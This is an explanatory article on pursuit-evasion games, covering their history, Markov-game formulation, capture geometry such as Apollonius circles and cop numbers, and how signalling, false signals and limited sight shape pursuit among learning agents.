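# Pursuit-evasion games as a testbed for cooperation, signalling and deception among learning agents

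## What is a pursuit-evasion game, and what are its four components?

In a pursuit-evasion game, one or more pursuers try to catch one or more evaders, who try to get away. Mathematicians have studied such games since the early 1950s, at first as models of missiles and aircraft. Roboticists use them to plan searches, and AI researchers use them to study how agents learn to act with and against one another. The players go by many names (predators and prey, cops and a robber, hunters and a rabbit), and the rules vary a good deal from study to study. Four components determine most of the rules: the arena and how players move in it, the teams, the information each side has, and the definition of capture.

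### A small game, move by move

One pursuit-evasion game can be played on a five-by-five board, with columns a to e running from west to east and rows 1 to 5 from south to north. The evader starts in the centre, on c3. Three pursuers, A, B and C, start on a3, c5 and e3, which leaves the south open. In each round the pursuers move first, and each may step one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. Then the evader must step to a free neighbouring square. No two players may share a square, nobody may leave the board, and every player can see the whole board. The pursuers win when the evader has no free square to step to.

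| | A | B | C | Evader's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a3 | c5 | e3 | (on c3) |
| Round 1 | b3 | c4 | d3 | c2 |
| Round 2 | b2 | c3 | d2 | c1 |
| Round 3 | b1 | c2 | d1 | none possible |

In rounds 1 and 2 the pursuers leave the evader one free square, so it has no real choice. By round 3 it is on the south edge, where it has only three neighbouring squares, and the pursuers fill all three. They could not have finished sooner, because three pursuers cannot block all four neighbours of a square away from the edge, and the edge is two steps from the centre.

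If we change the arena by joining its north edge to its south edge and its west edge to its east, a player who walks off one side comes back on the opposite side. Such toroidal boards are common in this research. The square south of c1 is now c5, so the evader steps there in round 3 and the chase continues. It never ends, because every square on this board has four neighbours.

Removing C from the original board changes the teams. In round 1 the evader can then go east to d3 as well as south to c2, and the two remaining pursuers can trap the evader only in a corner. This component also covers who shares a reward with whom. If all three pursuers played but only the one who closed the last gap were rewarded, A might do better to wait until B and C had committed themselves, and the evader might escape in the meantime.

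A change to the information component can hurt the pursuers as much. Suppose they see the evader but not each other. In a 2000 survey of multiagent systems, Stone and Veloso describe a rule that Stephens and Merx proposed for this situation in 1990, in which each pursuer heads for the nearest square next to the evader. In round 2 of the game above, with the evader on c2, A on b3 is one step from both b2 and c3, and B on c4 is one step from c3. If both head for c3, only one gets in and b2 stays open. Stone and Veloso report that pursuers following this rule do block one another and that it is not very successful.

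The last change is to the definition of capture. A pursuer now catches the evader by standing next to it, which amounts to a capture radius (the distance within which a pursuer counts as having caught the evader) of one square. A's first step, to b3, ends the game. The board, the players and what they see are unchanged, but one pursuer can now do a task that took three working together.

The division into four components is a convention, and other authors divide the subject differently. *Search and Pursuit-Evasion in Mobile Robotics* (Chung, Hollinger and Isler) also uses four headings, but they are the environment, the information available to the players, the limits on their speed and turning, and the meaning of capture, with none for the teams. *A Review of Research on Pursuit-evasion Games* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the settings under five headings. Stone and Veloso list seven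 parameters, including how the evader moves. That parameter fits the four components used here a little awkwardly, because an evader that moves at random and one that tries to escape can play under identical rules but are very different opponents. It seems best to count the difference under the teams, since it concerns who is playing.

### History

Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician, worked from 1948 to 1954 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, gives his account of how the subject began. Mathematicians at RAND kept proposing ways for a missile to home in on an aircraft, and each time someone objected that the aircraft might do something else. Isaacs concluded that nobody could identify the best pursuit without also considering the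 best evasion.

He worked this out in an internal paper, *Games of Pursuit*, which *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) dates to November 1951. In one of its problems, a police car chases a pedestrian through city streets that form an endless square grid. The pedestrian moves one crossing at a time, in any direction. The car moves two crossings at a time but may not turn left or make a U-turn. These rules make the problem interesting because the car is faster but the pedestrian is more agile.

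A mathematical journal rejected the paper, and the theory stayed inside RAND's reports until Isaacs published his book *Differential Games* in 1965. The title refers to differential equations, which describe how the players' positions change over time. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pursuit game* entry, the pursuer's state x follows ẋ = f(x, u) and the evader's state y follows ẏ = g(y, v), where u and v are the controls each player chooses at every instant, such as a steering angle. Capture typically means that x comes within a set distance ℓ of y. Isaacs called the two players Pursuer and Evader in every game in the book, whatever it was about. In the preface, which appears in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, he admits that this led some readers to think the subject was only about chases.

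*An annotated bibliography on guaranteed graph searching* (Fomin and Thilikos, 2008) traces a second line of work to an article in a cavers' journal about finding an explorer lost in a system of dark tunnels. In 1976 Torrence Parsons modelled the tunnels as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and the explorer as an evader who can move at any speed and whom the searchers cannot see. He asked for the smallest number of searchers that guarantees finding the evader. An equivalent version replaces the evader with poisonous gas that fills the tunnels and flows back into any cleared stretch the searchers leave unguarded. A single straight tunnel needs one searcher, who walks it from end to end. A loop needs two, because gas can always flow back in behind a single searcher.

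The version that researchers on artificial agents took up came from Boeing. *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources* (Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala, 1986) introduced what later authors call the pursuit domain, in which four pursuers on a grid try to surround a single evader. According to *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios* (Asher, Zaroukian and Barton, 2018), the purpose was to show how different degrees of cooperation and control among the pursuers affect the efficiency of capture. Isaacs and Parsons had asked what a side can force against the best possible opposition, whereas the Boeing report compared ways of organising a team against an evader that moved at random.

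### The game as a model for learning agents

Researchers who want agents to learn such a game usually write it down as a Markov game. It has these parts:

- players, numbered i = 1, …, n;
- a set S of states, where a state s describes the whole situation at one step;
- for each player a set Aᵢ of actions;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the chance that the next state is s′ if the present state is s and the players take the actions a₁ to aₙ;
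- for each player a reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Several agents act step by step. The current state and their joint actions determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward each agent gets. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. In the opening game, a state consists of the four positions, which have 303,600 possible arrangements, and whose turn it is. Each pursuer has five actions, and the transition rule is deterministic. One possible reward rule takes a point from each pursuer and gives the evader a point for every round that passes without capture.

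A player's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes, written πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), where aᵢ is the action and oᵢ is the observation. In the opening game, oᵢ is the whole state. Under partial observability, it is only part of the state, as when a pursuer sees only the four squares around it. The agent then usually needs memory too, because its current observation may not be enough to determine what it should do. Each agent aims for a policy with a high expected total of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

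This notation covers all four components. The arena and its rules of movement determine S, the Aᵢ and P. The rewards reflect the teams, since all pursuers receive the same reward and the evader receives one of opposite sign. The information component determines what each oᵢ contains, and the definition of capture specifies which states end the game.

What counts as a solution? Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. If J is the time to capture, which the pursuing side wants short and the evader wants long, a pair of strategies σ_P\* and σ_E\* is in equilibrium when

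J(σ_P\*, σ_E) ≤ J(σ_P\*, σ_E\*) ≤ J(σ_P, σ_E\*)

for every other σ_P and σ_E. The left half states that the evader cannot last longer by switching, and the right half that the pursuers, taken together as one side, cannot finish faster. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, stress why such strategies are attractive: each team gets a guaranteed result whatever the other team does. The play in the table is an equilibrium in this sense, with J equal to three rounds.

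Whether an equilibrium requires chance can depend on whether the players take turns or move at the same time. Chung and colleagues consider a graph in which every point connects to every other, such as five rooms with a door between each pair. If the players take turns, a single pursuer can walk into the evader's room. If they move at the same time, any deterministic rule fails against an opponent who knows it. At the equilibrium, both sides choose their next room at random, each room with equal probability, so the pursuer has a one in five chance of catching the evader on each move and needs five moves on average.

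Calculating an equilibrium is practical for small or well-behaved games. *A review of reinforcement learning approaches for pursuit-evasion games* (2026) finds that the classical methods often perform poorly in complex environments, with nonlinear systems, and when the participants' behaviour is highly uncertain. It presents reinforcement learning as the newer approach. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without being told what a good chase looks like. It starts with a poor policy, often a random one, plays many games, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

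Several agents can be trained independently or centrally. In independent training, each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In centralised training, the learning procedure can use every team member's observations and actions, commonly to estimate how promising a joint situation is, but each trained agent still acts on its own observation. Stone and Veloso also describe a more centralised version, in which a single controller moves every pursuer. With five moves each, three pursuers have a manageable 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint moves, but ten pursuers have nearly ten million.

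In self-play, the opponents are also learning policies, often copies of the agent or its earlier versions. Pursuers and evaders have different roles, so self-play in these games generally means that the two sides improve by playing against each other. Training sometimes includes saved older opponents so that neither side forgets how to beat them.

All of this makes learning harder than it would be for an agent alone. From A's point of view, the chance that its action leads to the state s′ is

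p_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_A, a_B, a_C, a_E) · π_B(a_B | o_B) · π_C(a_C | o_C) · π_E(a_E | o_E),

with the sum running over everything that B, C and the evader might do. P stays fixed, but the three policies do not, because their owners are learning too. So p_A drifts. Suppose A has learned that stepping to b3 pays, which it does as long as B closes the north. If B's policy shifts and B starts going elsewhere, the same step by A becomes worthless, though A has done nothing differently and the rules are as they were. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Centralised training takes away some of it, since the next state no longer looks unpredictable to a learning procedure that knows everyone's actions, but the value of a position still depends on how the others will play from there.

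An opponent's behaviour drifts towards whatever exploits the other side's weaknesses. An evader that finds the west badly guarded will learn to run west, the pursuers will learn to guard it, and the evader will then try the east. This can improve play on both sides, but it can also lead them to cycle, with each side relearning strategies it used much earlier in training. A capture rate therefore always describes a particular pairing of pursuers and evader. If pursuers catch a learned evader in 70% of games, the pursuers may be good or the evader may be bad, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone.

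### Signals, true and false

In the opening game everyone sees the whole board, so players can't learn anything about positions from a message, but they can learn each other's intentions. In the round 2 clash, A and B might both head for c3 and leave b2 open. If A can send B a message meaning "I take the west side" before they move, B knows to take c3. This is an explicit signal, a message sent over a channel that exists only for communication. In experiments with learning agents, the message is usually a number or a short string of numbers that has no meaning until the agents learn one in training.

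An implicit signal is information that others read from an agent's position or movement. Suppose the pursuers move one after another within their turn and can see each other. When A steps to b2, B learns that the west is blocked and that c3 is free for it to take, though A has sent no message. A had to make the step anyway, so the signal takes no extra effort. The evader also sees the step and can draw the same conclusion, so the signal is public.

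A false signal is a message or movement that benefits the sender by giving the receiver a false belief. Suppose the evader can write to the pursuers' channel. Just before round 2, it sends A the message that means the west side is taken. A believes it and, instead of moving to b2, heads for c3, where it gets in B's way. The evader can then escape through b2. The evader can also deceive the pursuers by moving. Once it has more than one way out, it can step west so that the pursuers think it is running that way and crowd that side, then double back through the gap they leave in the east.

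This definition requires a wrong belief and a gain that comes from it. Neither depends on the sender's intentions, so the definition can be applied to artificial agents, whose intentions are hard to establish. It also excludes some behaviour that looks deceptive in a recording. An evader that flips a coin at every step may be very hard to catch because the pursuers cannot predict its moves well, but it does not give them a wrong belief about where it is going.

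### Why the game is a candidate testbed

Asher and colleagues consider the pursuit domain useful for testing multiagent algorithms because it combines competition and cooperation. The pursuers share a goal that is directly opposed to the evader's. This arrangement gives agents reasons to cooperate, signal and deceive.

Pursuers benefit from cooperating because none of them gains when a partner fails. If they share a reward and capture requires several of them in the right positions, a pursuer can do well by moving to a square that brings it no closer to the evader but blocks an exit. Weintraub and colleagues write that the equilibrium of a game with several players on a team requires the strictest level of cooperation.

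Honest signals benefit teammates for the same reason. When A tells B which side it will take, B has every reason to believe it, because A would only hurt itself by misleading B. Opponents have conflicting interests, so one side may gain when the other holds a false belief. But a pursuer that knows a message comes from the evader has no reason to trust it, and a learning pursuer will probably learn to ignore it. Movement is harder to ignore, because a pursuer that stops watching where the evader goes will not catch it. False signals between opponents are therefore likely to appear mostly in how they move, or in messages whose sender the receiver has mistaken for a partner.

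The game is also small. Stone and Veloso present it as a toy domain, useful because it has few possible actions and a well-defined goal. They think it is a suitable abstraction of teams of robots because its agents move around in a world, but they do not claim it is as complex as a real-world problem. On a board of 25 squares, a researcher can replay a single move, change one player's position or block a message, and see whether the capture still happens. Researchers can rarely do this with people or deployed software.

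A given version of the game may not contain the behaviour someone hopes to study in it. The opening game requires no cooperation when the capture radius is one square. In the original pursuit domain, the four pursuers have to work together, but the evader moves at random, so Stone and Veloso treat it as part of the environment and not as an agent. That version therefore has no opponent that could deceive the pursuers or be deceived by them.

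## How do the arena and the number and speed of the players decide who wins?

A pursuit-evasion game can test cooperation only if one pursuer cannot win it alone. Whether a lone pursuer can win depends mainly on how fast the players are, how sharply they can turn and the shape of the arena.

### One pursuer on an open plane

The simplest case has one pursuer and one evader on an endless plane. Both can turn instantly, and the pursuer must reach the evader's exact position, which researchers call point capture. *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game* cites the classical result that the pursuer can force an interception if and only if it is faster than the evader. A pursuer that always runs straight at the evader closes the distance at a rate of at least the difference between their speeds, so a faster pursuer eventually catches the evader. An evader that is at least as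 fast as the pursuer can run directly away forever.

The speed ratio r is the pursuer's speed divided by the evader's. Together with the starting distance, it determines where the two can meet. Put the evader at the origin and the pursuer at (d, 0). If both run straight to a point (x, y) at full speed, they arrive at the same moment when the pursuer's distance to it is r times the evader's:

(x − d)² + y² = r²(x² + y²)

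For any r other than 1, collecting the terms gives

(x − d/(1 − r²))² + y² = (rd/(1 − r²))²

This is the Apollonius circle. Its centre lies on the line through the two players, at d/(1 − r²), and its radius is rd/|1 − r²|.

Suppose the evader is at 0 on a line and the pursuer is at 3, with distances in metres. The points that both can reach at the same moment, running straight at full speed, form a circle. If the pursuer is twice as fast, the circle's centre is at −1 and its radius is 2, so it surrounds the evader. Any straight path the evader takes will cross the circle, and the pursuer can reach the crossing in time. If the evader is twice as fast, the centre is at 4 and the radius is again 2, so the circle surrounds the pursuer and the evader can choose a direction that never touches it. At equal speeds, the circle becomes a straight line halfway between them.

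*One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021) gives a faster pursuer a strategy for capturing the evader as close as it likes to the Apollonius circle drawn at the start, however the evader turns. The result holds only for point capture, when the players can turn freely and there are no obstacles.

### Surrounding a faster evader

Seen from a faster evader, the circle around the pursuer covers a range of directions. The two lines from the evader that just touch the circle mark the edges of that range. The sine of the angle between either line and the line to the pursuer is the circle's radius divided by the distance to its centre, or

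[rd/(1 − r²)] / [d/(1 − r²)] = r

The pursuer therefore blocks an angle of arcsin r on each side, regardless of its distance d from the evader. At half the evader's speed, a pursuer blocks 30° on each side whether it is 3 metres away or 300.

If n equally fast pursuers stand evenly around the evader, neighbours are 360°/n apart. The angles they block cover every direction only if arcsin r is at least 180°/n, which means r ≥ sin(180°/n).

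| Pursuers | Angle each must block | Lowest speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 0.87 |
| 4 | 90° | 0.71 |
| 6 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.26 |

*Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulated three pursuers, each with a capture radius of one metre, at speeds on either side of the threshold. Each pursuer watched its two nearest neighbours and shifted towards the larger gap while closing in. When the pursuers moved at 0.9 times the evader's speed, they had blocked every direction after nine seconds and then caught it. At 0.8 times its speed, each pursuer could block only about 106°, which left at least 41° open, and the evader got away. The evader followed one fixed rule in both runs, fleeing mostly from the nearest pursuers, so the simulation illustrates the threshold but doesn't show what a cleverer evader could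 do.

### Why a closed ring is not yet capture

*A cooperative pursuit-evasion game of a high speed evader* defines a perfectly encircled formation as one in which the evader has no instantaneous escape path. However, Fang and colleagues cite a proof that the pursuers cannot capture an evader from this formation. The angles the pursuers block close the ring only if the evader picks a direction and keeps to it.

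If six pursuers, each half as fast as the evader, are evenly spaced around it, the angles they block just touch. The evader can still escape by running midway between two of them, A and B, which then stand 30° to either side of its path. To keep the same bearing from the evader, a pursuer has to match the part of the evader's velocity that is at right angles to the line between them. For A and B, that is half the evader's speed (sin 30°), which they can just manage. C, the next pursuer round from A, stands at 90° to the evader's path and would have to match its full speed. It can't, so it slips towards the rear and a gap opens between A and C. If A drops back to cover that gap, one opens between A and B instead. The evader turns into whichever gap opens and escapes. With three or four pursuers, a straight dash opens no gap, so the evader has to manoeuvre more.

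Under point capture, adding pursuers doesn't help if the evader is faster. *Escaping an Infinitude of Lions* (Abrahamsen, Holm and colleagues, 2020) proves that an evader with even a slight speed advantage can survive forever against infinitely many pursuers, provided none of them starts exactly where it stands. The proof builds the evader's strategy one pursuer at a time. The evader has a route that avoids the first pursuer. When the second gets in the way, the evader circles it at a very small distance and uses a little of its spare speed to catch up with the original route. It avoids the third with an even smaller detour, and so on. Chernous'ko proved the result for any finite number of pursuers in 1976.

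*Constraint Conditions of Successful Capture in Multi-Pursuers vs One-Evader Games* states that slower pursuers can always capture the evader if their speed ratio exceeds sin(π/n), the evader starts inside the polygon they form, and neighbouring Apollonius circles touch or overlap. Under point capture, this claim contradicts the proof by Abrahamsen and colleagues. It could be true only if the pursuers have a capture radius, and then the size of the polygon should matter too.

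A capture radius ℓ changes the geometry. Garcia and Bopardikar, in *Cooperative Containment of a High-speed Evader*, replace the Apollonius circle with an egg-shaped curve called a Cartesian oval. At each point on it, the pursuer's distance equals r times the evader's distance plus ℓ. The blocked half-angle becomes

arccos( [√((1 − r²)(d² − ℓ²)) − rℓ] / d )

and d no longer cancels. With r = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, a pursuer 10 metres away blocks about 36° on each side, and one 3 metres away blocks almost 50°. Four pursuers at that distance can therefore cover every direction, where the simple condition requires six.

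Even then, the pursuers can lose by moving badly. Garcia and Bopardikar place five pursuers with a speed ratio of 0.6 around an evader so that they block every direction. When each one runs straight at the evader, the usual greedy baseline, a wide gap soon opens between two of them and the evader escapes through it.

Fang and colleagues give a condition that does guarantee capture. The evader must start inside the ring of pursuers, and neighbours must stay no more than 2ℓr apart, where ℓ is the capture radius and r is the slowest pursuer's speed ratio. Since r is below 1, neighbouring capture circles overlap and the evader cannot pass between them. In their example, twelve pursuers with a capture radius of 3.1 metres form a ring with a radius of 10 metres. By their formula, a ring of this size needs at least eleven pursuers at the speed ratio they used, 0.95, while the sin(π/n) condition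 requires only three. Guaranteed capture of a faster evader in the open therefore requires many pursuers, a large capture radius or a ring that is already tight at the start.

### Equal speeds

At equal speeds, a pursuer's blocked half-angle is 90°. A lone pursuer still fails on an open plane, but several can now win by surrounding the evader. Abrahamsen and colleagues cite the result that a team wins under point capture if and only if the evader starts strictly inside the team's convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the pursuers. Casini and Garulli extend this to pursuers with a capture radius in *A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game*, using the convex hull of the pursuers' capture circles instead.

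One of their simulations shows that pursuers who start in good positions can lose their advantage if they don't coordinate. Three pursuers start at the corners of a triangle with sides 20 units long, with the evader in the centre. All the players move at one unit per second, and the capture radius is 1. The evader runs straight at the middle of one side. If all three pursuers keep running directly at the evader, after 5.59 seconds it leaves the region where they can force a capture. In a second run, the pursuers start the same way, but at 4.47 seconds two of them switch to running towards a point where both can catch the evader at the same time. They catch it after 20.64 seconds. Both runs have the same starting positions, speeds and first moves by the evader, so the difference comes from the pursuers' coordination.

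Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026), in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies*, prove that pursuers at least as fast as the evader can keep it inside their ring without communicating. Each pursuer needs to see only where the others are. When the evader reaches the line between two neighbouring pursuers, those two move outwards at right angles to the line, so the line moves at least as fast as the evader can. If the pursuers are strictly faster, they also capture the evader in finite time. A single faster pursuer could do that alone, so in this case the ring serves to confine the evader during the chase.

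### Walls and obstacles

Bounding the arena helps the pursuers, but how much it helps was unclear for years. In the 1930s Rado asked whether a lion (the pursuer) can catch a man (the evader) in a circular arena if both have the same top speed. For a long time, as Bollobás, Leader and Walters recount in *Lion and Man* (2009), the accepted answer was that the lion wins by staying on the straight line from the centre of the arena to the man. If the evader runs along the wall, a pursuer that starts at the centre catches it by the time the evader has run a quarter of the way round.

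In 1952 Besicovitch showed that the evader should not run along the wall. It should move in a series of straight steps, each at right angles to the line joining it to the centre and away from the side where the pursuer is. Every point on such a step is farther from the pursuer than from the evader, so the pursuer cannot catch it during the step. If step i has length tᵢ, Pythagoras gives the evader's distance s from the centre:

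sᵢ₊₁² = sᵢ² + tᵢ²

The steps can have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the evader can keep running forever. The sum of their squares is about 1.64, so an evader that starts at the centre never gets more than about 1.28 units from it. In a smaller arena, it can shorten every step by the same factor. The pursuer may get arbitrarily close to the evader but never catches it. Two pursuers are enough to catch the evader in a disc, and Bollobás and colleagues report that n pursuers are enough in an n-dimensional ball but n − 1 are not.

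The escape relies on point capture and continuous time, and most experiments with learning agents have neither. *A Pursuit-Evasion Toolkit* (Noori, Beveridge and Isler, 2015) analyses a version in which the players take turns and each may move one unit per turn. The old strategy of staying on the line from the centre to the evader now works, because the square of the pursuer's distance from the centre grows by at least 1 every round. In an arena with a radius of R units, the pursuer therefore wins within R² rounds, or 100 rounds if R is 10. This depends on the wall stopping the evader's retreat, and a lone pursuer can never win on the open plane.

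Obstacles inside the arena, by contrast, help the evader. Noori and colleagues point out that an evader can avoid a single pursuer of the same speed by circling one large obstacle. They also describe a strategy that lets three pursuers win in any polygon, whatever obstacles it contains. A single pursuer can win in an arena of any shape if it is faster than the evader and can turn freely. If it always follows the shortest route to the evader, that route shortens at a rate of at least the difference between their speeds.

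### Limits on turning

A lone pursuer that is faster than its target can still fail to catch it if it turns too slowly. In Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur game, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless car park. The car is faster but cannot turn more tightly than a circle of radius R, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. When the car is close, the pedestrian steps aside, and the car overshoots and has to come round again.

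Who wins depends on the speed ratio and on how the capture radius ℓ compares with R. Isaacs found that the car can force a capture from every starting position when ℓ/R is greater than

√(1 − 1/r²) + (1/r) arcsin(1/r) − 1

with the angle in radians. For a car twice as fast as the pedestrian, this comes to about 0.13, so with a turning radius of 6 metres it needs a capture radius of nearly 80 centimetres. If the car is only a quarter faster, the threshold rises to about 0.34 and the capture radius to 2 metres. Below the threshold, a pedestrian who starts in a good position can dodge indefinitely. Weintraub and colleagues describe a variant with two cars, in which the evader's turning is limited as well. Results for free-turning players do not carry over to robots or drones that turn like cars, even if the speed ratio is the same.

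### Graphs

Many learning experiments use boards or networks of rooms, which are graphs (points joined by lines). The corresponding mathematical game is usually called cops and robbers. *A proof of the weak Meyniel Conjecture* (Erde, 2026) states its rules. The pursuers choose their starting points, then the evader chooses its own. In each round, every pursuer may stay or move along one line to a neighbouring point, and then the evader may do the same. All players can see the whole graph and everyone's position. The pursuers win if one of them lands on the evader's point. The cop number of a graph is the smallest number of pursuers that can always win on it.

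One pursuer is enough to catch an evader on a path, but not on a ring of four points, numbered 1 to 4. If the pursuer starts on 1, the evader starts on 3, the opposite point. When the pursuer moves to 2, the evader moves to 4 and is opposite again. To finish the chase, a lone pursuer needs a position from which it can reach, in one move, every point the evader could occupy next, whether the evader moves or stays put. Neither the four-point ring nor an ordinary square grid has such a position. Two pursuers can win on the ring by starting on opposite points, because every point is then within one move of at least one of them.

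Three pursuers can always catch an evader on a planar graph, one that can be drawn on paper without its lines crossing. Aigner and Fromme proved this with a method, explained by Noori and colleagues, that also works in polygons with obstacles. The method relies on one pursuer being able to guard a whole shortest path between two points. Since no detour is shorter than the path, the evader cannot get from one part of it to another faster than the pursuer can move along it. After some manoeuvring, the pursuer can always capture an evader that steps onto the path. Two pursuers guard two such paths and confine the evader to the region between them. The third then guards a new path through that region. This confines the evader to one side of the new path, so one of the first two pursuers is free to divide the smaller region again. The pursuers have different jobs at each stage, and the two on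 guard might get no closer to the evader.

Other graphs can require many more pursuers. Meyniel's conjecture, now about 40 years old, is that a connected graph with n points never needs more than a constant times √n, and some graphs do need that many. Until recently, nobody could prove an upper bound of n raised to a fixed power below 1. In November 2026, Erde proved a bound of n^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, using a proof strategy developed with ChatGPT 6.1 Sol. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, this gives an upper bound of 1,000 pursuers for a graph of 10,000 points, compared with 100 if the conjecture is true.

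The proof uses a strategy that agents might also use. Against an evader that moves at random according to known probabilities, a pursuer predicts where the evader will be at some later time and goes there early. It then follows the predicted route backwards to meet the evader, updating its prediction after each move. The pursuer is using an opponent model, which is an estimate of what the other player will do next. A pursuer that simply runs towards the evader's present position uses none of that information.

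### Mixed teams and several evaders

When pursuers have different speeds, pursuer i blocks an angle of 2 arcsin rᵢ, and Fang and colleagues show that the team can close the ring around a stationary evader if these angles add up to at least 360°. Two pursuers with a speed ratio of 0.9 block about 257°, so a third can have a ratio as low as 0.79. The three can't be evenly spaced, because the slower pursuer needs its neighbours closer. If one pursuer is faster than the evader and turns freely, it can win by itself. A team's average speed can therefore be misleading, because a team of one fast and three slow pursuers may capture every evader without the slow ones.

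When there are several evaders, a pursuer must decide whom to chase. Suppose a pursuer moves at 2 metres per second and two evaders move at 1. The evaders start 3 metres from the pursuer, on opposite sides, and run directly away from it. The pursuer catches the first after 3 seconds, 6 metres from where it started. By then the second is 12 metres away, and catching it takes another 12 seconds. Two pursuers that chase different evaders finish in 3 seconds, a fifth of the time, but they gain little if both chase the same one.

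The choice is harder when the evaders are faster. Six pursuers moving at half an evader's speed are just enough to block every direction around one evader, so they cannot surround two that separate. They have to let one go, at least for a while, or rely on walls. How rewards are shared then also matters, because a pursuer rewarded only for its own captures may leave a useful place in the ring to chase the other evader.

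### Where a test of cooperation can begin

A pursuer that is faster than the evader and turns freely can win alone. So can a pursuer of equal speed in a simple walled arena where the players take turns. In either case, a team's high capture rate is not evidence of cooperation. An experimenter who wants partners to matter can make the pursuers slower than the evader, limit how they turn, or put a loop in the arena, for example by joining the edges of the board.

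These changes can also make the game impossible for the pursuers to win. Three pursuers at half the evader's speed can block at most half of its escape directions under point capture. In an open arena with a small capture radius, their failure would be very little evidence of how well they cooperate. The useful settings are those where one pursuer isn't enough but a team could win, such as Casini and Garulli's triangle.

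The thresholds also assume that the evader plays optimally, which a learned evader rarely does. In some experiments a learned team catches a faster evader, but a single pursuer might catch the same evader too, so it is worth testing one before attributing the capture to teamwork.

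## How does what each side can see change the game?

The conditions for capture in the previous section assume that all the players can see one another. When the pursuers lose sight of the evader, even a team that is fast and large enough to catch it may surround the wrong place. An evader that cannot see the pursuers may run straight into one.

### Full sight and total darkness

If everyone sees everything and the players take turns, the best moves follow from working backwards from capture. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *R2PS*, do this for pursuit on a graph. Let D(p, e) be the number of rounds that pursuers at positions p need to catch an evader at e when both sides play as well as possible. D is 0 once the pursuers have caught the evader. Otherwise

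D(p, e) = 1 + min over p′ of { max over e′ of D(p′, e′) }

where p′ runs over the positions the pursuers can move to and e′ over the evader's possible replies. If D is infinite, the evader can escape forever. A player with this table only has to look up its next move, and has no need to remember, guess or randomise.

Seeing the evader is of little use without such planning. Lu and colleagues tested two pursuers on ten maps against an evader that played from the table. The pursuers could always see the evader and took the shortest route towards it, but they caught it in at most 8% of games on nine maps and in 29% on the tenth.

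Isaacs described the opposite extreme at the end of *Differential Games*. In his princess and monster game, the evader (the princess) and the pursuer (the monster) are in a completely dark room. Both know the room's shape, but neither knows where the other is until they are within the capture radius, which is small compared with the room. The pursuer moves at a known speed, the evader may move as it likes, and the payoff is the time to capture. The game stayed unsolved until the late 1970s, when Shmuel Gal found strategies for both sides. The evader goes to a random place, waits there for a time that is neither too short nor too long, then goes to another random place and repeats. The pursuer divides the room into many narrow rectangles, searches one at random, and repeats.

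The evader can roughly double the average time it takes to be caught by moving randomly. Suppose the room measures 100 square metres, the capture radius is half a metre and the pursuer moves at one metre per second. The pursuer searches a strip one metre wide, so it covers one square metre per second. If the evader stays still, a systematic sweep of the room takes 100 seconds and finds it after about 50 on average. If the evader keeps moving to new random places, the pursuer gains nothing from having already searched part of the room. It has about a 1% chance of success each second, so it needs about 100 seconds on average.

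The evader waits because moving risks running into the pursuer, even one standing still near the middle of the room, where many routes cross. But if the evader waits too long, the pursuer can complete much of a systematic sweep before the evader moves again. The wait should therefore be much longer than the time needed to cross the room and much shorter than the time needed to search it.

Even a straight corridor is a difficult case when neither player can see the other. Suppose the pursuer takes one unit of time to walk from end to end. If the pursuer starts at a random end and walks to the other, the evader can wait in the middle until just before the pursuer would arrive, then run towards one end. Half the time the evader runs into the pursuer at about time 0.5, and half the time it survives until time 1, for an average of 0.75. More elaborate random strategies for the pursuer lower this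 average by about 8.6%, to roughly 0.69, but nobody has proved what the best possible figure is.

### Keeping track of a hidden evader

Most games fall between these extremes. The pursuers see the evader some of the time, and the rest of the time they have to work out where it could have gone. On an open plane, an evader of speed 1 that has been out of sight for t steps may be anywhere in a disc of area πt². The disc covers about 79 square units after five steps and 314 after ten.

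A pursuer that also moves at speed 1 and sees 5 units in every direction can search at most 10 new square units per step. The disc grows by about 2πt per step, which exceeds 10 before the second step. From then on, the area where the evader could be grows faster than one pursuer can search it, unless walls stop the growth or the pursuer can guess which way the evader went.

On a graph, the pursuers can keep an exact list of the points where the evader might be. Lu and colleagues update this list each round by adding every point the evader could have reached in one move, then removing every point the pursuers can see is empty. If a pursuer sees the evader, the list shrinks to that one point. The pursuers also keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each point on the list. Since they don't usually know how the evader chooses its moves, the default is to treat all moves as equally likely.

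Take a corridor of numbered squares, with the evader last seen on square 5 and free to step either way or stay put. After one unseen move, squares 4, 5 and 6 each have a probability of 1/3. After two, squares 3 to 7 have probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If a pursuer now sees that squares 3 and 4 are empty, the remaining probabilities scale up to 1/2 for square 5, 1/3 for square 6 and 1/6 for square 7. The pursuer has learned something about the evader without seeing it. (An evader that knows the pursuers reason like this can try to mislead them.)

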